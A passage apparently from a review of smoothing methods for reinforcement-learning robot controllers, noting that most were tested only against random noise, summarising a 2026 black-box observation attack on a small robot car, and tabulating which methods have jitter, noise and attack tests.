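There appear to be no published attacks on continuous controllers trained with CAPS, L2C2, LCP, LipsNet or ASAP, even in the studies from 2025 and 2026. The robustness tests of these methods, like those of CATS, used random noise. For example, LCP was tested with a noisier height map, and Kwak and Hwang added sensor noise to their robot-arm simulations with ASAP.

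A test on a real robot shows that such results may reveal little about an attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), a small car drove around an indoor track. Its policy received the car's speed, its turning rate and 128 numbers summarising the camera image. Without access to the policy's network, the attacker trained a substitute on recorded drives, learned a model of the car's motion, and used both to choose the perturbations.

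Under attack, the car left the track in 17 of 19 drives, typically after 93 of 300 steps. Under random noise with the same limit, it stayed on the track in all five drives. The attack raised the car's rate of speed and turning violations to 65%, while the noise left it at 8%, about the same as with no disturbance. The attacker altered the computer's internal summary of the image rather than the scene in front of the camera, which would be harder to alter. The policy did not use any of the smoothing methods, so the test doesn't show how much smoothing would have helped.

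The table lists the published tests of each method. The methods with the most jitter measurements have no known attack tests, while the studies with the strongest attacks did not measure jitter. Spectral normalisation has both kinds of test, but the jitter measurements come from robots and the attacks from Pong.

| Method | Jitter measured | Random-noise test | Attack test | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
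| Action-rate reward | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| CAPS | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| L2C2 | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| ASAP | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| CATS | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| LCP | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| LipsNet and LipsNet++ | Yes | Yes | None found | – |
| SR2L | No | Yes | Yes | Action-difference; Robust Sarsa on imitation policies |
| SA-PPO and SA-DDPG | No | Yes | Yes | Action-difference and return-minimising |
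| Liu-Lipschitz and similar limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, on imitation policies | Action-difference and Robust Sarsa |
| Spectral normalisation | Yes | Yes, in Pong | Yes, in Pong | Action-difference |
| Sandwich layers | No | Yes, in Pong | Yes | Return-minimising on the pendulum, action-difference in Pong |
| SortRL | Not applicable (discrete actions) | None found | Yes | Mostly action-changing, one guided by estimated return |
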